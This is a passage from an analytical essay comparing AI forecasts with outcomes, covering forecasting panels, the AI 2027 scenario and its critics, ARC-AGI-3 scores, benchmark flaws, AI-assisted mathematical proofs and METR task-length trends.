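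The pioneers who spoke in public were not typical of their field, though, as people with startling opinions are more likely to publish them. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists, and nearly all thought that machines with adult human intelligence were at least twenty years away. They split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. AI Impacts found a similar gap in later data, where the predicted dates in surveys were about a decade later than those in public statements by similar people.

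This record is a good reason to distrust dates based on instinct, but not to think the event won't happen. If forecasters always said "in twenty years", they would be wrong for decades until one of them was right by chance.

In *The Errors, Insights, and Lessons of Famous Artificial Intelligence Predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's criticism and a book by Kurzweil. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

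### Panels of forecasters

A panel avoids some of these problems, because everyone answers the same question and the organisers record the answers in advance. The 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters argued about threats to humanity also included short-term questions. The organisers checked the first 38 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* They included four on how well AI would do in tests. Three of the tests were standard sets of questions, and the fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to what actually occurred:

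| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Reading long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the people with the best record of predicting politics did worst. But all four results depended on the same technology, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

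The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend. A person's accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to their views on long-term dangers, so the results can't be used to decide whose estimate of the risk of extinction to believe.

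The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best model of 2026 would solve 14% of the hardest problems on a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* therefore suggests that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader objected that the set had only fifteen problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, so GPT-5.2 exceeded it by about three.

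Other results support the same conclusion, however. In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. By early March, one forecaster had found that the task-length prediction they made that January, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), was too cautious.

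*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. If mathematicians accept the proof, AI will have solved one fourteen years before the forecast's deadline.

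On Metaculus, by contrast, the community's forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, when it stood at August 2028. The question's odd definition may be part of the reason. A single system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used in a now-defunct competition, do well at school mathematics and at resolving ambiguous pronouns, and learn to explore every room in an old Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. Hardly anyone is trying to build such a system. Companies train their chatbots to admit that they are machines, and there is little demand for one that can play the game. Pinker's point about synthetic wood applies here, because the date depends partly on whether anyone tries to meet the definition.

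80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also objects that people who forecast AI on Metaculus are unusually interested in it. In a separate survey about AI progress in 2025, respondents expected higher scores on some tests than models achieved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to give bolder forecasts. Broad panels have mostly guessed too low about AI while enthusiasts have sometimes guessed too high, so it matters which forecasters are being quoted.

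### An imagined future with dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the kind of detailed story about machines overtaking people that Pinker objects to. But its five authors, who include Alexander and are led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it so that others could grade its predictions. In the story, a company called OpenBrain builds agents that write code, uses them to speed up its own research, and goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. In one of the two endings, the machines kill everyone.

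Kokotajlo had already published a similar story in 2021, about the years to 2026. Alexander says of it in *Introducing AI 2027*, "He got it all right", before listing exceptions. America restricted chip exports to China about two years earlier than in the story, a machine beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier, and the story's wave of AI propaganda never came. The forecast was still impressive, although this assessment of it comes from Kokotajlo's co-author.

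None of the story's authors had 2027 as their median forecast when it appeared. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Lifland said that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. He also said that a vaguer story is more likely to be true but gives people less to check, a trade-off one would expect from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

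### The quarrel over the model

The story was based on a computer model of when AI would outdo the best programmers. One version extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. If the trend is exponential, every doubling takes the same time. The authors gave a lot of weight to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because they thought someone who can handle a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from a one-day project to a two-day project may require many.

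The arithmetic of that curve is peculiar. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5, the next 4.05, and so on for ever, but the total never exceeds 50 months. Within about four years, then, the model's machines can do tasks of any length at all. The starting point also matters surprisingly little:

| Doublings needed | Same time for each | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
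| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |

Starting from tasks a thousand times shorter adds ten doublings. This delays the predicted date by more than four years on the ordinary curve and by eleven months on the faster one. If a model gives nearly the same answer whether today's machines are good or a thousand times worse, that answer depends mostly on the shape of the curve.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argued that the forecasters had poor reasons for the faster curve, had left out important variables, and had shared a graph that did not match their own model. Lifland had released a revised model that June, which met some of the objections, but titotal thought most of them still applied.

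The forecasters had read the critique in draft and took it well. Lifland mainly argued that their model was the least bad available and that publishing it let others find its mistakes. Some bystanders took a middle position. *The practical value of flawed models* says its writer had already set the chance of the faster curve to about zero when trying out the code, but still considers such models useful. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* finds titotal too strict in places about how closely a curve must fit past data.

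Titotal was right on the main points. The authors later confirmed that the graph contained an error, and Lifland wrote in 2026 that his own forecast of 2030 now looked better than the model's answer of December 2028. "Least bad" is also a weak recommendation, because a forecaster who has only poor models can be less sure. A bad model doesn't make the forecast wrong, but readers shouldn't treat the model as a reason to believe the date.

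An earlier model erred in the other direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when people could afford enough computing to train a machine as capable as a brain. In a review that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Alexander finds that she was close on spending and the price of computing. But her dates were much too late because she assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a fourfold gain and a gain of more than two hundredfold.

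### Marking their own work

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the story, graded its first year. They estimated that in 2025 things had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the story's start of 2027 would come 32 months after publication instead of 21, in December 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. They also expected a slowdown in computing, so they moved the events of the story's 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

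Some of the individual results were:

- The best score on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified, was to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue was to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.
- The leading company's value was to reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI's did so in October.
- The leader was to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors put the real gap at two months at most.

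They also judged most of the story's descriptions to be on pace, including its portrayal of coding agents as useful but unreliable. They admitted that one long passage had already been true when they wrote it.

The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors averaged by category so that computing wouldn't dominate, and this happened to give them a lower mark.

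In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. The new estimate isn't quite comparable with the earlier one because it leaves out the older predictions, including the mid-2025 programming score, which had been one of the worst misses. The forecasters also reported new misses. The public was paying less attention to AI than in the story, at least on the survey they had chosen, and China had not merged its AI projects under the state.

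So the forecasters chose what to predict, how to average and what to drop, and then graded the results themselves. They published the spreadsheet, and nothing suggests that they cheated, but an outside grader would have been better. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also expected AGI by 2027, and an outsider has graded his predictions. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind.

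The graded predictions, which were for 2025, were about revenue, test scores and computing, and most of them continued existing trends. The story's startling claims are about machines that take over AI research and then far surpass people. A score of 65% or 75% on the 2025 predictions is decent evidence that the authors understand the industry, but much weaker evidence for those later claims. Kurzweil's modest forecasts also did better than his spectacular ones.

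At least one sceptic has also made a dated prediction. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. "Particularly" and "meaningfully" leave some room for argument, but the prediction could still prove wrong. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which is only a few months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance.

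### The newest dates

Individual forecasters have changed direction more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows a group of them and finds that only one moved to an earlier date in 2025, while everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one, including Kokotajlo. He forecasts the arrival of the *automated coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

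That summer he and his colleagues added a simpler way to estimate the date. Suppose AI now doubles the speed of a company's programmers, a gain of 1, and that this gain doubles every 5 months. Suppose also that companies would prefer the machines once programming is 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028. But Kokotajlo's rough lower limit for the present speedup is 1.04 times, a gain of 0.04. Going from 0.04 to 19 takes almost nine doublings, which leads to the spring of 2030.

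The doubling time is the least certain part. It draws on two surveys of Anthropic's staff seven months apart. The first gave a typical speed-up of 1.25 times and the second 4 times, but the first covered only heavy users and reported a median, while the second used a different kind of average. After a correction for one unusually strong model, the surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which Nordmann would recognise as another trend drawn through two points. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to two other researchers who had the impression that the gain doubles more slowly.

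*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gave its panel a much harder target. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
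| Brendan Halstead, his colleague, summer 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the "weakly general" tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, some needing a robot | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 |

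The last two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. The median expert puts a quarter of that probability before 2039 and half before 2050, so the overall chances are roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Halstead's figures are also conditional. Since that summer, he and his colleagues have been forecasting what will happen if companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so nobody could call the forecast wrong if governments slowed the work down.

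Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from differences in definition. A company could replace its programmers years before any machine outdoes the best lawyers, teachers and accountants at nearly everything they do at a desk. Only the harder Metaculus target requires a machine to do manual work. People also disagree about when the same target will be met. The panel's experts placed a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

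## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2039 or 2065, but some of the sceptics' claims apply to machines that already exist. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on material absent from their training. Pinker expects machines to outperform people at some tasks but not others.

### Games without instructions

A system may score well on a test only because it was trained on similar questions. The AI researcher François Chollet therefore prefers to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released its third test of this kind in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

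The test consists of 135 simple video games on a grid of coloured squares. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". In each game the first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers tried to make every game different, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 of the easier games and kept the other 110 private.

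The score depends on the number of moves. If a good human player finishes a level in 20 moves and a machine takes 40, the machine gets (20/40)², or 25%, for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a machine that finishes only the first three, each in twice the human number of moves, gets

(1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25% = 10%

so a score of 10% doesn't mean that a machine solved one game in ten.

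The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it. Most people would probably fail at some of the games, so the human standard is set by the players who succeeded.

These are some of the scores on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models:

| Model | Tested in 2026 | What the model kept between moves | Score |
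|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Its own notes | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Its own notes | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Its own notes | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Its own notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Its hidden reasoning and summaries of earlier moves | 99.9% |

The last two rows describe the same model in different *harnesses*, the software that surrounds a model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness discards a model's reasoning after every move and keeps only what the model wrote down. OpenAI's harness preserves the reasoning and condenses the older parts. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier model's 7.8%. The comparable figure is 62.7%, still a very large improvement on 0.50% within six months.

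The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, but OpenAI's is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such general settings as long as they were available to every customer and nobody had developed them for the test.

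With its memory preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The test's designers admit in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that they had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people even after learning to win. But Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while the human players received about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they finished it.

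Other companies soon caught up. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. These results may come from either kind of harness, so they are not directly comparable with the 62.7%. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which ARC Prize listed in October, scored only 0.42%.

### How new the games were

The models had presumably never seen the private games, but they may have been trained on similar ones. ARC Prize found signs of this with its two earlier tests, which used puzzles made of coloured squares and gave the model each colour as a number. While working on such puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had told it what the numbers meant or which test it was taking. ARC Prize concluded that puzzles from the tests were well represented in Gemini's training data.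 A company could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions.

Claude Opus 5's results were harder to judge because Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 results with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on the previous model on Witness too, but by far less. In a game with common mechanics, its output gave the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thought training on games of this type would produce this pattern. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be a fluke, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on a few of ARC Prize's own games. Both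 explanations may be partly right, and only Anthropic knows what it used in training.

Landgrebe and Smith's prediction is worth taking seriously only if it means that machines will fail at new *kinds* of problem. If a new kind of problem must resemble nothing in the machine's training, the games are a poor test of the prediction. People would have trouble meeting that condition too, since the human players had years of experience with screens, puzzles and moving objects. The results therefore weaken the prediction but don't refute it.

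The game results don't affect Landgrebe and Smith's wider claim about open-ended surroundings, because each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Partly for this reason, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Dreyfus's argument about relevance holds up less well, because a model on a digital computer identifies which squares matter without being told. The games don't test his argument about the body, because playing them doesn't require one.

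### Tests with mistakes in them

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high scores are poor evidence because the tests are bad. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in published software. A model has to repair each fault so that the program passes the software project's own tests. Leading models were scoring nearly 80% when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results.

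OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve. It found serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct repairs, in 82 of them (59.4%). It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

Remembered solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct work make it look worse. If no model could fairly pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The 85% that *AI 2027* predicted for mid-2025 may therefore have been impossible to reach fairly, though the actual score was also well below 83.6%.

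A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that models are less likely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it was released, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith find the contrast striking, but they acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder. The gap therefore doesn't show how much of the earlier success came from memory.

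Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. When Epoch introduced the hardest section in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected section. Some of that rise could come from the corrections, because models lose marks for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. But if 42% of the original section had been faulty, a perfect solver should still have scored about 58%, so the errors can't explain why earlier models scored only 5%.

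Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. One was the FrontierMath score of a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Such changes make differences of a few points between companies' models unreliable, but they aren't a reason to doubt a rise of ninety points.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody should infer general intelligence from such scores. But their criticism explains the progress much less well, since several of the faults they describe would have lowered scores.

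### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't remember the solution to an unsolved problem, but someone has to check that the problem really was unsolved. In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, replied that the model had only found existing solutions that he had missed. The employees withdrew the claim, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports.

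Real results followed within months. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. In September it claimed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and on 6 October it published more than 700 papers by the same unreleased model. One contained a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had done this would have won "an instant Fields Medal", the subject's best-known prize. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that some of the other papers had to be corrected or withdrawn. A large number of papers is therefore weaker evidence than a single result that others have checked.

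On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes are below any given number. Below a million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true figure is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error in such estimates with the points where a function, now called the zeta function, equals zero. His hypothesis is that all these points, apart from some that are easy to describe, lie on a single line. If so, the error can grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number. For a million, it can't be more than about 550.

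Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, rather than an ordinary proof. A small program called the kernel checks the argument and rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The number of mistakes Claude made along the way doesn't matter, because a faulty step would not pass.

A proof that passes such a check might still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis, or it might have passed because of a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers dealt with both risks in about a day. They used two separate tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the expert-reviewed statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. They then ran the proof through several checkers written by different people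 in different programming languages. On 21 November they declared the proof correct.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein repeated the main checks on computers at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a much shorter version, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version passed his checks too.

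In December there was very little doubt that the proof was valid, but no person fully understood it. A 265-page guide that Rubinstein had drafted with the help of AI still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. The institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

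Alpöge also chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he admits he has not mastered. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a machine can do together, but weaker evidence that a machine would have found the right approach alone.

Even so, hardly anyone expected it so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

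Pinker's argument that knowledge of the world requires observation and experiment survives all this, because mathematics hardly depends on either.

### What a proof leaves open

The Riemann result doesn't refute Lucas and Penrose, who argued that machines lack something that mathematicians have. Lucas allowed that a machine might reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour. His argument is about a statement that a formal system can't prove, and any statement proved in Lean is, by definition, provable in Lean's formal system.

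Gödel's limit also applies to the verification. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they will never accept a false theorem, but that proof assumes that set theory is reliable, as do the people who trust the checkers. Lucas's argument therefore still stands, although it now matters even less in practice. If machines do lack a special kind of insight, they didn't need it for the most famous open problem in mathematics. Penrose could say that Alpöge supplied the insight, and the shared credit makes this hard to rule out.

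Test scores and proofs don't affect Searle's argument, because he assumed that the machine's answers would be good. Lean's kernel is a clear example of what he had in mind. It compares the shapes of symbols, as the device that printed sentences about whales did, and nobody thinks it understands prime numbers. Alpöge was in a similar position for part of the proof, because he was handing over symbols he couldn't fully explain. Searle would ask whether Claude understood those symbols, and the proof doesn't show whether it did.

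Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is unaffected for another reason. It concerns whether a machine could learn to behave *like a person*, while ARC-AGI-3 and Lean measure only success. Astra played the games by inventing an algebraic shorthand for the positions of objects and the order of its moves, which few human players would do. The results do make it less useful to call present systems "decoys", as van Rooij and colleagues do, because a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is very capable, even if it may be a poor theory of human thought.

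### Better at some things and worse at others

The systems of 2026 are as uneven as Pinker said they would be. Astra, which did so well at unfamiliar games, scored no higher than OpenAI's previous model on the main index that the testing company Artificial Analysis used at the time. The Next Web reports that Astra was better at long office tasks and made up answers less readily, but was worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning about long documents. This one release doesn't refute Alexander's forecast, but it shows that a model's abilities don't always improve together.

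The difference between the harnesses also supports Pinker's remark about pixie dust. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness with its reasoning setting at maximum, and 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with that setting turned off. The model was the same size in both cases, so the gain came from better memory management, which is the kind of engineered mechanism Pinker thinks intelligence requires. But engineers found it quickly, and OpenAI described the two settings in July, four months after the test came out.

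Research is a harder test than games or proofs because a researcher also has to judge whether a result means anything. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave unpublished research questions connected with NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

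The study covered only two cases, and the companies have released stronger models since. The researchers who judged the work had also studied the same questions, so they may have been unusually demanding. Still, the agents could carry out a project but couldn't produce conclusions that specialists would accept, and Pinker would expect that gap. The weakness doesn't show in mathematics, because Lean can reject an invalid proof without any specialist.

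The best-known measurements of how AI models do on longer work come from METR, which defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks are programming. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. It was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026.

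METR calls any of these figures above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks of that length. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. Few employers would trust a model with a two-day job unsupervised if it failed half the time. The task lengths for 80% success are much shorter, such as the three hours that METR reported that spring.

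Pinker is therefore right about the present. But one poor release doesn't show that machines have stopped improving at any particular ability, so these results give little support to his "probably always". The length of task has doubled about eight times in three years, or about every four and a half months. At that rate, five more doublings would take it from 16 hours to 512, about three months of full-time work, by early 2028. No one knows whether the trend will last that long, and METR doesn't yet have the tasks to find out.
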